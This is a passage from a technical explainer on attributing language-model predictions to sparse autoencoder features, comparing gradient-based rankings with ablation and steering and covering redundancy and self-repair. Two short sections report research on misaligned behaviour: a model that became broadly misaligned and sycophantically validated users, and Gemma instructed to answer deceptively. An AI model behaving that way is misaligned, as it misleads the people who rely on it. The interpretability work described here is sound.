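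Specificities as high as 169 may be limited to the toy model. Bal repeated the audit on a published SAE for GPT-2 small, using 83 concepts and a lower similarity threshold of 0.5. Only seven features passed, and one of them was never active. The median specificity was 1.63, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 5.34. The interval includes 1, so general damage alone could explain the result.

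### Steering in both directions

Steering can push a feature much further than ablation does, and in either direction:

$$x' = x + \alpha\, m_i\, d_i$$

Here *mᵢ* is typically the largest activation of feature *i* in some collection of texts, and *α* sets the strength and direction of steering. Positive steering strengthens the feature, and negative steering pushes against it. For a supporter, positive steering should raise the score and negative steering should lower it. For an opposer, these effects should be reversed.

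Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026) prefer steering to ablation in *Many Are My Names*, a study of how Gemma-3-4B-IT represents its default assistant and the characters it plays. In a preliminary check, ablating a single feature rarely changed behaviour they already knew was tied to it, probably because other features or token positions carried the same information. Steering avoids this kind of false negative because it adds a signal instead of removing one of several copies.

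They argue for using both directions because each can reveal an effect that the other does not. Strengthening certain narrative features made the writing more literary. Pushing against them removed the literary style, as one might expect, but also made the model stop playing its character and comment on the task as the assistant.

However, such strong steering pushes the model far from its normal states. Danilov and colleagues used *α* = ±2. Suppose feature E, which has an activation of 1 and a slope of −2 here, has a maximum activation of 10. Ablation would lower its activation by 1 and raise the score by 2. Negative steering would lower its activation by 20 and raise the score by 40 if the slope stayed constant, which is unlikely over such a distance. Danilov and colleagues acknowledge the problem and draw conclusions only from the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size.

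A consistent effect from steering is weak evidence that a feature has any special role, because random directions often produce one too. For each feature, the researchers generated 72 texts, in six groups of 12, and had a language model judge whether steering produced a consistent change. A feature passed if the change appeared in at least 10 of the 12 texts in at least two groups. They then ran the same test on 50 random directions in each of three layers, at realistic strengths. In the earliest layer 72% of the random directions passed, compared with 60% in the middle layer and 40% in the latest. The nature of the effect can still be informative. Most of the random directions that passed had no clear effect across the six groups, and none of them brought out the assistant as some real features did.

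Ablation is more relevant than steering for explaining a prediction the model has already made, because steering can produce effects that the feature did not have on that prompt. In Bal's toy model, one SAE feature was never active when a certain input was present, so ablating it then had no effect. Steering it in the negative direction, however, raised the matching output 310 times as much as it changed the others.

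### Restoring a feature instead of removing it

A researcher can also test a feature by corrupting the prompt so that the prediction fails, then restoring that feature's activation from the original run. Restoring a supporter should raise the score and restoring an opposer should lower it, the reverse of the effects expected from ablation. Zhang and Nanda used this kind of experiment to detect the two negative name mover heads.

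Heimersheim and Nanda stress that removing and restoring features are not symmetric. If the answer requires two features at once, removing either one breaks it, but restoring only one does nothing because the other is still missing. If either feature is enough, restoring one brings the answer back, but removing one changes nothing because the other is still there.

Removing a component and restoring it can give different pictures of its role. In an imaginary mechanism that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize", an attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer combines the two words and promotes "Prize". Removing either the head or the neuron breaks the completion. Restoring only the head in a run on random words doesn't bring the completion back, because "Peace" is still missing. Restoring only the neuron does, because its activation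 from the original run already contains the result of the earlier steps.

The two experiments therefore suit different questions. The documentation for *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score answers, recommends replacing activations in the working run to find out which components must stay intact, and restoring them in the other run to find out which are enough alone to change the outcome. It suggests zero ablation when there is no second prompt to compare with. Removing features from the working run is the more natural way to test a list of supporters and opposers, since the ranking describes what each feature contributed to that run. If removing a candidate supporter has no effect, restoring it in the other run is a useful second test.

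## How well the rankings predict the effects of intervention

Signed contributions take far less computation than ablations, but they are useful only if they predict the effects of ablation. In direct comparisons with ablation rankings, signed contributions identified influential features much better than activations did. The evidence is more mixed for the sign, which determines whether a feature counts as supporting or opposing the prediction.

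### Estimates against single ablations

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues tested how well activations and signed contributions predicted ablation effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, using the prompts about John's mood and Kobe Bryant. They zeroed every active feature, one token position at a time, and measured the change in the logit difference. The correlation with the ablation effects was about 0.81 for signed contributions and 0.12 for activations. A straight-line fit therefore accounts for about 66% of the variation in effects using contributions and 1.4% using activations, which are the squares of the correlations.

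On the Kobe Bryant prompt, the five features with the largest ablation effects were those for Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, his team. The same five had the largest signed contributions, in a different order. The Lakers feature ranked 70th by activation, the California feature 97th and a feature for Los Angeles area codes 162nd, so a researcher who read only the top of the activation ranking would have missed them. Three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest ablation effects, compared with eight of the ten features with the largest contributions.

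A ranking could score well here just by finding features related to basketball and California. To check for this, Templeton and colleagues also asked the model for the biggest rival of Bryant's team, with "Boston" as the expected answer. Ablating the Kobe Bryant and Lakers features again had the largest effects, but ablating the California and Los Angeles features had little effect. The contributions therefore reflected which features the model used to answer the question about the capital, not only which features were related to its subject.

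The evidence comes from only two prompts and one layer. For some other prompts, the top features mostly reflected the input or the output and revealed no intermediate steps. A correlation over hundreds of features can also depend mainly on a few large effects, so the correlation could be 0.81 even if the ranking gave many weak features the wrong sign. If the correlations used signed effects, the one for activations is low partly because activations are never negative and so can't distinguish positive effects from negative ones.

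Guo and colleagues made a much larger comparison, covering about 43,000 combinations of prompt and feature in GPT-2, two Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B. The tasks included naming capitals and simple arithmetic. For each combination, they zeroed the feature at every position except the first and compared the resulting change in the log-probability of the correct answer with the change estimated from that prompt's own gradient. The average correlation within a task was 0.94 in GPT-2 and 0.97 in Llama-3.1-8B, but only 0.60 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.57 in Gemma-2-9B.

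The estimates were almost exact in two models and only moderately good in the other two. The models differ in architecture, SAE and layer studied, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference in accuracy. It also covers only features that a statistical method had already selected for each task, whereas Templeton and colleagues ablated every active feature.

### Removing the top of each list

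A researcher can compare two rankings by removing the top K features of each as a group and seeing which removal hurts performance more. Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Input Activations*, did this for Gemma 2 9B Instruct on SQuAD, a set of questions about short passages. One ranking used each feature's average activation over the prompt, and the other used the average of gradient times activation. For each ranking, they zeroed the top K features at every token and counted how often the model's answer still matched the reference exactly. They used only questions that the model had answered correctly, so the match rate before ablation was 100%.

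| Features zeroed | Exact matches, ranked by activation | Exact matches, ranked by gradient times activation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.79% | 80.45% |
| 10 | 91.81% | 51.21% |
| 20 | 85.47% | 39.48% |
| 30 | 75.42% | 37.80% |
| Half the number active at the last token | 53.42% | 30.58% |

Removing the single feature with the largest estimated contribution did more damage than removing the ten most active features. Removing the ten features with the largest estimated contributions did slightly more damage than removing the largest set chosen by activation.

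General damage is an unlikely explanation for this gap. The most active features add the longest vectors, so if damage depended only on how much an ablation removes, ablating the top features by activation should have done at least as much damage. Shu and colleagues also zeroed the features at the bottom of each list, which left at least 98% of the answers intact. This is a weaker check, because they chose those features for having little influence and did not match their activation to that of the top features.

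The experiment leaves out the reconstruction error, which could have made the model more fragile in every run. But zeroing the lowest-ranked feature without the error still left all answers correct, so omitting the error was not enough by itself to make the answers wrong.

The experiment can't test how well the method identifies opposing features, because Shu and colleagues discarded every feature with a negative estimate, and accuracy started at 100%, so it could only fall. The table is good evidence that gradient times activation finds features the answer depends on, but a method that classed every opposing feature as irrelevant would have done equally well.

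Shu and colleagues also tried to transplant an answer by zeroing the top features for one question and inserting the values of the top features from another question about the same passage. The model gave the other question's answer in 8.0% of cases with the top ten features by contribution and in 4.6% with the top ten by activation. Removing ten features spoiled nearly half the answers, so the ranking seems much better at finding features an answer depends on than at finding enough features to produce one.

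Guo and colleagues chose sets of up to ten features and tested them on separate prompts. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by estimated contribution changed the answer's log-probability more than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or a regression coefficient. They also had a larger effect than sets chosen by FDFI, a statistical method that accounts for dependence between features, in 23 of the 28 combinations, but the confidence interval for the average difference included zero.

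Part of the advantage may come from the signs of the contributions. Guo and colleagues chose each contribution set to maximise the absolute value of the summed contributions, which favours features that all push in the same direction. The other methods ignored direction, so the effects of their features could partly cancel. Three supporters contributing 2 each change the score by 6, while two such supporters and an equally strong opposer change it by only 2. The experiment doesn't separate the benefit of knowing the signs from the benefit of knowing the sizes.

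### Predicting the direction of an effect

In the earlier example about the language spoken in Turkey, FDFI ranked one feature 23rd, and the gradient correctly identified that feature as an opposer. The gradient predicted that zeroing it would cause a rise of 0.224 in the standardized units that Guo and colleagues use, and the measured rise was 0.201. For the feature that FDFI ranked first, the predicted change was 0.012 and the measured change was 0.015.

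Zeroing the opposer had the same effect on two other prompts, raising "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy, again close to the predictions. The effects are small, and none of these ablations changed the model's top answer. The example was chosen partly because contributions had beaten FDFI on the task, so it isn't evidence that they usually do.

Among single-feature ablations with a measurable effect, the gradient predicted the correct sign 92% of the time in GPT-2, 91% in Gemma-2-2B, 93% in Gemma-2-9B and 97% in Llama-3.1-8B. This is the most direct evidence that the sign of a contribution is meaningful. Judging these accuracies also requires knowing the share of ablations that lowered the answer's probability. If 90% did, calling every feature a supporter would be right 90% of the time. Given the correlations within tasks, the gradient probably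 did better than such a rule, at least in GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B.

For comparison, Guo and colleagues predicted the same effects without gradients. Across similar prompts, they fitted a straight line relating the answer's log-probability to the strength of the feature's direction at the last position. They multiplied the line's slope by the change in strength that ablation causes at that position. This predicted the correct sign in only 17% to 35% of cases, which is worse than chance.

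The comparison makes the statistical method look worse than it is. Many features are inactive at the last position, so the method predicts no change for them, and Guo and colleagues count every prediction of zero as wrong. Their counts also allow a fairer comparison, limited to the 331 combinations of feature and task for which both the straight line and the average gradient estimate predicted an effect that was not negligible. The signs agreed in 217 of these, or about two thirds. The statistical method is therefore still a poor basis for sorting features into supporters and opposers, but it is not systematically wrong.

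A better statistical method would not remove the difficulty. Suppose that features 1 and 2 always have the same activation, and the score equals that activation on every prompt. At least three different models would produce exactly these observations:

$$S = a_1, \qquad S = a_2, \qquad S = 2a_2 - a_1$$

On a prompt where both activations are 5, zeroing only feature 1 lowers the score by 5 if *S* = *a*₁, leaves it unchanged if *S* = *a*₂, and raises it by 5 if *S* = 2*a*₂ − *a*₁. Feature 1 could therefore support the prediction, have no effect on it or oppose it, and no analysis of activations and scores from ordinary prompts could determine which.

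Guo and colleagues prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the model's vector in a direction along which the observed vectors do not vary, the observations are compatible with any first-order effect, positive or negative. The proof allows a wide range of models, so assumptions about the model could narrow the range of possible effects. In their experiment, each group of comparable prompts has at most eleven members, so the differences between their vectors span at most ten dimensions. Nearly all of a typical steering vector lies outside that span. More prompts would help only if they separated activations that usually occur together. A researcher with access to the model can instead compute the gradient or ablate the feature.

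Even with gradients, averaging activations and slopes separately over prompts can reverse the sign of a feature's estimated contribution. Suppose a feature has an activation of 10 and a slope of −0.5 on one prompt, and an activation of 2 and a slope of +1.5 on another. Its contributions are −5 and +3, which average to −1, so on average it opposes the answer. But its average activation is 6 and its average slope is +0.5, which multiply to +3. Guo and colleagues found that multiplying the averages, rather than averaging the products, gave the wrong sign for 26% of their estimates in GPT-2, 17% and 18% in the Gemma models, and 4% in Llama-3.1-8B. A ranking over many prompts should therefore multiply activation by slope on each prompt before averaging.

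### How far a feature can be pushed

A gradient describes small changes, so the estimates should get worse as the intervention gets stronger. Guo and colleagues measured this by steering each feature in both directions at the last position. When the steering was as strong as the feature's highest observed activation, the gradient estimate had the correct sign for about 95% to 98% of the features that FDFI had selected. The estimate was off by more than half its own size for 4% to 24% of them, depending on the model. At five times that strength, the share rose to between 65% and 74%.

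As pushes get larger, the estimates stop reliably predicting the order of the features' effects before they stop reliably predicting the sign. With small pushes, the feature with the largest estimated effect also had the largest measured response in all 28 combinations of model and task. This was true in 16 of the 28 when the push equaled the maximum activation, 10 at twice the maximum, and 5 at five times the maximum. Choosing a feature at random would succeed in about 3. In their study of characters, Danilov and colleagues steered at twice the maximum activation, where the largest contribution is a doubtful guide to the strongest feature.

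Signed contributions can still be a good way to find candidates for steering, as Dupre la Tour and Mossing found when they looked for features behind unwanted behaviour. One of their models had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become more broadly misaligned. They sampled 35 pairs of answers from it, each with a misaligned and an acceptable answer to the same prompt. Another model sometimes endorsed a simulated user's beliefs when it should not have, and they used 148 pairs for that one. For each model, they selected the 100 features whose contributions differed most between the two kinds of answer.

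They then steered against each feature in the misaligned model and towards it in a separate, aligned model, and had GPT-5 grade the answers. Compared with 100 features they had chosen by differences in activation, more of these 100 features changed the behaviour, and the average change was larger. This was true for both steering directions in both cases. In the first case, several features with no obvious link to health ranked near the top, including ones associated with the words "outrage" and "fraudulent".

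In both cases, the same feature had the largest contribution difference and was the strongest for steering towards the behaviour. Steering with it raised misalignment by 53% and undesirable validation by 40%, and strengthening it made the model write provocatively and aggressively. Two cases are too few to expect that the feature with the largest contribution difference will generally be the strongest for steering.

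The two lists also differ in what they compare. The list by contribution compares two answers from one model, while the list by activation compares two models. This follows from the method. Dupre la Tour and Mossing average contributions over the tokens of the prompt, and a language model's vector at one token does not depend on later tokens. Both answers therefore share the same prompt vectors *xₜ*, and only the gradients differ. If *g* and *g′* are the gradients of the loss for the misaligned and the acceptable answer, and *x̄* is the average vector, the difference in contribution at position *t* is

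$$\delta_{i,t} - \delta'_{i,t} = -\big((g_t - g'_t)\cdot d_i\big)\big((x_t - \bar{x})\cdot d_i\big)$$

Every feature would have the same activation for both answers, so a ranking by activation has to use another comparison, such as one between two models. Differences between two models can include anything that changed in training, whether or not it affects the behaviour under study. The experiment shows that ranking by contribution was more useful in practice, but it can't show how much of the advantage came from the gradient and how much from comparing answers to the same prompt. It also didn't test the features that most opposed the behaviour, because the selection left them out.

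### Contributions to a probe instead of the model

The least favourable results are in Xie and Al-Moubayed's *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026). They used GPT-2 small, an SAE for layer 7 and sentences from film reviews. They trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the SAE's activations whether a review is positive. They then calculated how much each feature contributed to the probe's prediction, using integrated gradients, gradient times input and SHAP, which divides a prediction among its inputs by a rule from game theory. Finally, they steered or ablated the features in GPT-2 and measured how much this changed the logit of "wonderful" minus the logit of "awful".

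With a linear probe, the absolute contributions of 116 features correlated with the size of the steering effect at 0.26. The signed contributions correlated with the signed effect at −0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero. With a small neural network as the probe, the corresponding correlations for SHAP were 0.28 and −0.16. The three methods' results correlated far more strongly with one another (0.42 to 0.80 for the neural network) than with the effects of intervention, so agreement between methods is poor evidence that any of them is right.

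These contributions explain the probe's prediction, but the interventions measure GPT-2's preference between two words. Xie and Al-Moubayed chose this measure to find out whether a feature matters to the language model and not only to the probe. A contribution can therefore be correct for the probe and still not predict the effect of an intervention. For example, a feature might help the probe recognise a positive review without making GPT-2 any more likely to write "wonderful".

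The way they averaged the contributions may also explain the missing direction. For a linear probe, all three methods reduce to the same formula:

$$\Phi_i = w_i\,\big(\bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{test}} - \bar{a}_i^{\,\mathrm{background}}\big)$$

*wᵢ* is the probe's weight, and the two averages are the feature's mean activation in 2,000 test sentences and in 100 background sentences. Both samples come from the same collection of reviews, so the two averages should be about equal, and the sign of any measured difference is largely due to chance. Suppose a feature has a weight of +2 and averages 0.50 in the test sentences and 0.55 in the background. Its contribution is −0.1, so it appears to oppose the prediction despite its positive weight. A different background sample could easily make the contribution positive.

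The probe's weights, which do not include this difference, had a correlation of 0.41 with the direction of the steering effect. This supports the explanation and suggests that the near-zero result comes mostly from averaging against a similar reference set, not from gradients. The size of the contribution would be affected less, because features with more variable activations tend to have larger chance differences.

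Contributions for individual sentences predicted the direction of ablation effects better than averaged contributions did, but still only weakly. Among features active in the sentence, they correlated with the signed effects at 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the neural network. The averaged contributions had correlations of −0.31 and −0.44, so most of the apparent advantage of sentence-level contributions comes from how badly the averages performed. Averages predicted the size of an effect about as well as sentence-level contributions for the linear probe and clearly better for the neural network.

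In another experiment, Xie and Al-Moubayed controlled the source of a change in sentiment by either adding a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence or deleting the only emotional word in a sentence. They then measured how well the contributions identified the features whose activations had changed. The AUC was 0.792 for additions but 0.520 for deletions, which is close to chance. The logit difference moved in the expected direction in 70% of the additions and 77% of the deletions, so the deletions did affect the model.

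They suggest that a deletion spreads its effect over many features, each of which changes too little to detect. Token position could be another reason, because they read activations only at the last token. Adding a clause to the end of the sentence replaces that token, but a deleted word may be several tokens earlier. A feature that responded to the deleted word may also be inactive in the edited sentence, in which case ablating it there would do nothing. The results are a reason for caution when using a list of active features to explain what is missing from a prompt, but they don't show that contributions generally fail to predict effects in one direction.

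*Decodability is Not Causality* also compares a probe with the model, but ranks features separately for each. The researchers told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer deceptively and asked it whether factual statements were true. The probe ranking used the alignment between each feature's decoder direction and a probe for truth. The model ranking used the average absolute gradient of the logit of "True" minus the logit of "False". Only 2 of the top 16 features and 12 of the top 100 appeared in both rankings.

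They then ablated 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| How the 16 features were chosen | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Best match to the probe's output, using alignment and activation | 17.6% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Highest alignment with the probe | 6.1% |
| Highest absolute gradient | 5.4% |
| Random | 0.8% |

The ranking in the fourth row uses the gradient alone, which can put inactive features at the top, like feature F in the earlier example. Its result therefore need not contradict the evidence that gradients find influential features. The best set in the table was selected using activation and the probe's output, without any gradient of the model's answer.

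The random features match the others in number but not in activation, so most were probably inactive, which makes 0.8% a poor measure of general damage. A better comparison is between the features high in both rankings and those most aligned with the probe. Ablating the aligned features removed 13.9% of the vector's length, compared with 5.7% for those high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers.

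When a list contains both supporters and opposers, the effects of removing them can partly cancel. Removing the 96 highest-ranked features shared by both rankings changed 31% of the answers. Removing all 126 changed only 10%, because the last 30 pushed the score in the opposite direction. Both rankings used absolute values, so neither could have predicted this drop.

In a test with 16 shared features and 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed from "False" to "True". The model had originally answered "True" 710 times and "False" 90 times, so about 12% of the "True" answers and 4% of the "False" answers changed. "True" answers were therefore more likely to change, but the difference is smaller than the raw counts suggest.

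### What the disagreements turn on

Results on how well rankings predict the direction of an intervention's effect range from more than 90% correct signs to no correlation. The table shows how much the tested rankings differ.

| Study | Ranking | Output explained | Test of direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Templeton and colleagues | Gradient times activation, per prompt | The model's | Correlation with ablation over all active features |
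| Guo and colleagues | Gradient times activation, per prompt | The model's | Sign of each ablation effect |
| Shu and colleagues | Gradient times activation, averaged over tokens | The model's | None, because only positive estimates count |
| Dupre la Tour and Mossing | Difference in contribution between answers | The model's | Steering both ways, for one end of the list |
| Xie and Al-Moubayed | Contributions averaged over sentences or for each sentence | A probe's | Correlation with signed effects |
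| *Decodability is Not Causality* | Absolute gradient, or alignment with a probe | The model's or a probe's | None, because the rankings have no signs |

Xie and Al-Moubayed report the only near-zero result for direction, using contributions that explain a probe and averaging them against a similar set of sentences. Guo and colleagues found high agreement when they measured contributions to the model's own output and tested them on the same prompt. These results are compatible because a feature's sign can depend on the output and the prompt.

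A researcher could largely settle how much each difference matters by taking the same 116 features in GPT-2 small, calculating their contributions to "wonderful" over "awful" on each sentence, and ablating them at the same positions. If the signs then agreed about as often as Guo and colleagues found, the probe and the averaging would account for the poor result. If they still disagreed, the cause would more likely be the SAE, the layer or the task.

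Guo and colleagues used the same method in all four models, with per-prompt gradients and the model's own output, but the correlation between contributions and ablation effects was above 0.9 in two models and about 0.6 in the two Gemmas. In models like the Gemmas, a researcher can use contributions to narrow down the candidate features, but should then rank those by ablation.

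## Redundant and interacting features

In the five-feature example, the effect of removing one feature did not depend on which others were present, so the effects of single ablations added up. In real models, the effect often does depend on the other features. Ablating a feature that matters may leave the score unchanged because something else in the model has the same effect. When several features work only in combination, ablating any one of them may remove the whole score, so each appears to account for all of it.

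### Two small examples

Let *u* and *v* be the activations of two features, and let the cost of a removal be the fall in the score. Suppose first that the two features push the score up to a ceiling of 3:

$$S = \min(u + v,\, 3), \qquad u = 3, \quad v = 2.5$$

The activations add up to 5.5, so a small change in either leaves the score at 3. Both slopes are therefore zero, and so are both signed contributions. Removing *u* lowers the score to 2.5, removing *v* leaves it at 3, and removing both lowers it to 0.

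Now suppose that each feature needs the other:

$$S = u \times v, \qquad u = 2, \quad v = 3$$

Removing either feature alone lowers the score from 6 to 0. These two drops add up to 12, but removing both features together lowers the score by only 6.

| | min(*u* + *v*, 3) | *u* × *v* |
|---|---|---|
| Signed contributions of *u* and *v* | 0 and 0 | 6 and 6 |
| Cost of removing *u* | 0.5 | 6 |
| Cost of removing *v* | 0 | 6 |
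| Cost of removing both | 3 | 6 |
| Interaction | +2.5 | −6 |

The last row is the joint cost minus the two single costs, a quantity that *Conditional Co-Ablation* also uses, for whole sets of logits:

$$I_{uv} = C_{uv} - C_u - C_v$$

When two features both support a prediction, a positive interaction means they can partly replace each other, and a negative interaction means they depend on each other.

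With the ceiling, a gradient ranking would discard both features, and single ablations would discard *v* and make *u* look weak. Integrated gradients does better if it moves both features together from zero. The score then rises over the first 55% of the path, giving *u* a contribution of about 1.6 and *v* about 1.4. These values predict the single ablations poorly, but they add up to the correct drop in score from ablating both features.

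### Later layers that compensate

Researchers first saw a model compensate for ablation in GPT-2 small, on the sentences about John and Mary. *Conditional Co-Ablation* reports that removing the three name mover heads changes the logit difference by only 0.28 from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects. Wang and colleagues had found large drops for the same three heads because their method kept the backups from responding.

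McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, looked for compensation in a 7-billion-parameter model. They replaced the output of one layer at a time on 1,209 factual prompts and measured how the direct effects of later layers on the predicted token's logit changed. In their examples, a later attention layer promoted the token more after the replacement, which they named the Hydra effect. Late MLPs, which normally lower the most likely token's logit, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

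Erasure and backup components can both make a feature's ablation effect small. Suppose a feature adds 2 to the score. Under erasure, a later component responds by subtracting 2, so the feature has no net effect on the score. With a backup, a later component adds 2 only when the feature is missing. Ablating the feature leaves the score unchanged in both cases, but the feature supports the prediction in the original run only in the backup case. Ablating the later component alone distinguishes the two, because the score rises by 2 under erasure and stays the same with a backup.

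Erasure is often partial. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which one component adds *x* to a logit and a later one responds by subtracting 0.7*x*. Removing the first component also removes this response, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. The paper defines self-repair as the change in the logit minus the change in the removed component's direct effect, so self-repair here is 0.7*x*.

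Rushing and Nanda ablated individual attention heads in several models on ordinary text. Self-repair was common in later layers but usually incomplete, and it varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original effect, so removing a helpful head improved the prediction. They concluded that a single mechanism was unlikely to explain self-repair.

One mechanism they identified is layer normalisation, which can make a supporter look like an opposer. If *σ* is the divisor before ablation and *σ′* the divisor after it, and no later layer responds, the logit changes by

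$$\Delta \ell = \left(\frac{\sigma}{\sigma'} - 1\right)\ell + \frac{\sigma}{\sigma'}\,\Delta \mathrm{DE}$$

where ΔDE is the change in the head's direct effect. Suppose the logit is 10, the head contributes 0.4, and removing it shortens the vector enough to make *σ*/*σ′* equal to 1.05. The rescaling adds 0.5 and the lost contribution subtracts 0.42, so the logit rises by 0.08. Rushing and Nanda saw such rises when they zeroed a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, where only normalisation could respond. They estimate that normalisation makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, but treat this figure as rough. Holding the divisor at its original value during the ablation avoids the problem.

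More recent evidence suggests that much of the compensation comes from components that were already opposing the prediction. Ahmad and colleagues weakened the one or two neurons that carry about half of a model's true-or-false verdict, then measured the contribution *E* of other directions further on. As the dose *λ* went from 1 (no change) to −1 (the values for the opposite answer), the contributions followed a straight line:

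$$E(\lambda) = \mathrm{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

A direction with a negative slope *γ* is a counterweight, meaning it lowers the verdict's score more when the core neurons raise the score more. Of 81 directions, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. One neuron in Gemma-2-9B lowered the verdict's score by 2.1 in the unmodified model. As the researchers weakened and then reversed the core signal, the neuron lowered the score less and eventually raised it by 3.9.

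Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence against a sudden switch within that range, though another smooth curve might also fit. The share of counterweights may not be typical, since Ahmad and colleagues chose directions that promote or suppress words for truth and falsity. They attribute at most 4.5% of the responses they checked to normalisation, far below Rushing and Nanda's estimate, but the two studies used different tasks and components.

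Counterweights may not explain all compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M, one at a time. By the tenth removal, copy suppression had fallen almost to zero, while the response from backup heads had grown. When the researchers removed only the retrieval heads' direct input to selected later heads, the backup response did not appear. Losing that direct input is therefore not enough to trigger the backup response.

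These experiments ablated layers, heads and neurons, and McGrath and colleagues left open whether features show a Hydra effect. Removing an SAE feature could cause the same kinds of response, because later layers receive only the edited vector, but these studies do not show how large the responses would be.

### Concepts that do not match single features

Redundancy can also come from how the SAE divides up a vector. In feature splitting, several features each cover part of what a person would call one concept. For example, *A is for Absorption* reports one feature in Gemma-2-2B that responds to tokens starting with a lowercase "l" and another that responds to those starting with a capital "L". To detect such splits, the researchers trained a classifier on a few features and checked whether adding one more made it clearly better at recognising the first letter.

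A ranking can understate the importance of a concept that is split across several features, even when the features' effects add up exactly. If five features each contribute 1 to the score, their shared concept contributes 5, but each feature ranks below an unrelated one that contributes 2. If instead any one of the five is enough for later layers to produce the full effect, removing them one at a time doesn't change the score.

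Feature absorption is harder to notice because a feature is inactive on some inputs that match its description. One feature in a layer-3 SAE for Gemma-2-2B is active on most words that start with "S", but not on "short". A separate feature for the word "short" is active instead, and its decoder direction includes some of the "starts with S" direction. Its decoder is only about a fifth as aligned with that direction as the main feature's, but its activation is about five times as large as the main feature's on other words, so it adds a similar amount of that direction.

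The researchers asked the model for the first letter of "short" and scored the correct letter's logit against the mean of the other letters. Ablating the "short" feature had by far the largest effect. After they removed the "starts with S" part from that feature's decoder direction, ablating what remained had no significant effect. Ablating the main "starts with S" feature would therefore correctly show that it did nothing on "short", but it would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't use the concept.

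Absorption occurs because an SAE is trained to use few features. The word "short" always starts with "S", so an SAE can represent both the word and its first letter with one active feature instead of two and still rebuild the vector exactly. In a toy model with four artificial features, the SAE recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only together with another.

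The researchers found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones. Their measure probably misses many cases, because it counts only those where the main features are completely inactive and one other feature has a dominant effect.

### Removing fifteen name features

*From Correlation to Cause*, from May 2026, tests the effect of removing features together. Its five stages run from stating hypotheses in advance to using features as monitors, but only the stages of finding and ablating features are relevant here. The SAE covers the last token position at layer 9 of GPT-2 small, on sentences like the one about John and Mary. It has 1,024 features, of which about 87 are active at a time.

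The study rebuilt the vector from only the K most active features on each prompt. The most active feature explained 25% of the variance, the top ten 84% and the top twenty 95%. The fifteen features most selective for particular names together explained only 31%. The features a researcher would pick for this task therefore leave most of the variance unexplained. The study did not ablate the most active features, so these percentages do not show how much the prediction depends on them.

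Removing one name feature when its name is the right answer caused the average fall of 0.67 mentioned earlier. That average covers ten features, with individual falls ranging from 0.30 for "Eve" to 1.16 for "Jane". The study later gives the average as 0.89 on ordinary prompts and doesn't explain the difference.

Features that responded more exclusively to their name as the right answer tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56. But with ten features, a correlation at least this strong in either direction would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so this is weak evidence that selectivity is a misleading guide to a feature's effect.

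The study then removed the most selective features together.

| Name features removed | Average logit difference | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.71 | 100% |
| 1 | 3.60 | 98.4% |
| 3 | 3.54 | 98.4% |
| 5 | 3.47 | 98.4% |
| 10 | 3.32 | 98.4% |
| 15 | 3.33 | 98.4% |

The paper concludes that the model has redundant pathways for this task. That may be true, but the table is weak evidence for it. The top ten features belong to ten different names out of sixteen, and each has almost no effect when another name is the answer. A prompt therefore loses about one relevant feature at most when the study removes all ten. If each name is equally often the answer, simply adding the single effects predicts an average fall of

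$$\frac{10}{16} \times 0.67 \approx 0.42$$

The measured fall was 0.39, which can be explained without assuming that these features compensate for each other. The model kept predicting the right name mainly because losing 0.67, or even 1.16, from a typical score of 3.7 does not reverse the answer. A stronger test would remove every feature that supports the right name on a given prompt, including features at earlier positions. Joint ablation can do far more damage in other settings. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, removing nine features together cut accuracy from 100% to 18.4%.

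### When removing more features has less effect

In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) studied AI agents that can call external tools, such as a financial data service. They trained a probe to predict from SAE features whether the next step needs a tool. They then set the highest-ranked features to zero and measured the average absolute change in the probe's estimated probability.

| GPT-OSS 20B features removed | Average absolute change | Decisions changed |
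|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.236 | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 0.431 | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 0.384 | 4 of 10 |

Removing twenty features had less effect than removing ten, perhaps because some of the extra features pushed the prediction the other way. The effect is an unsigned average, so it doesn't show how much supporters and opposers cancelled. A change of 0.236 could come from five weak supporters, or from strong supporters and opposers that nearly balance. The average also counts a fall of 0.4 on one step the same as a rise of 0.4 on another.

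The probe adds up weighted features and converts the total to a probability, so removing more features that all push in the same direction can never make the change smaller. If the twenty features include the first ten and the test used the same steps, the extra features must have reversed some of the change on at least one step. But Tatsat and Shater used only ten steps per model, so a single step could account for the whole difference between 0.431 and 0.384. Reporting each feature's weight times its activation would have shown directly which way each feature pushed.

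In Gemma 3 27B, removing even 200 features changed the probability by only 0.146 on average and reversed one decision in ten. Tatsat and Shater suggest that the probe's signal is spread over more features in this model. For both models, the ablation changed only the probe's input and not the vector inside the language model, so it cannot show whether these features affect the agent's own decision to call a tool.

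### Cumulative curves

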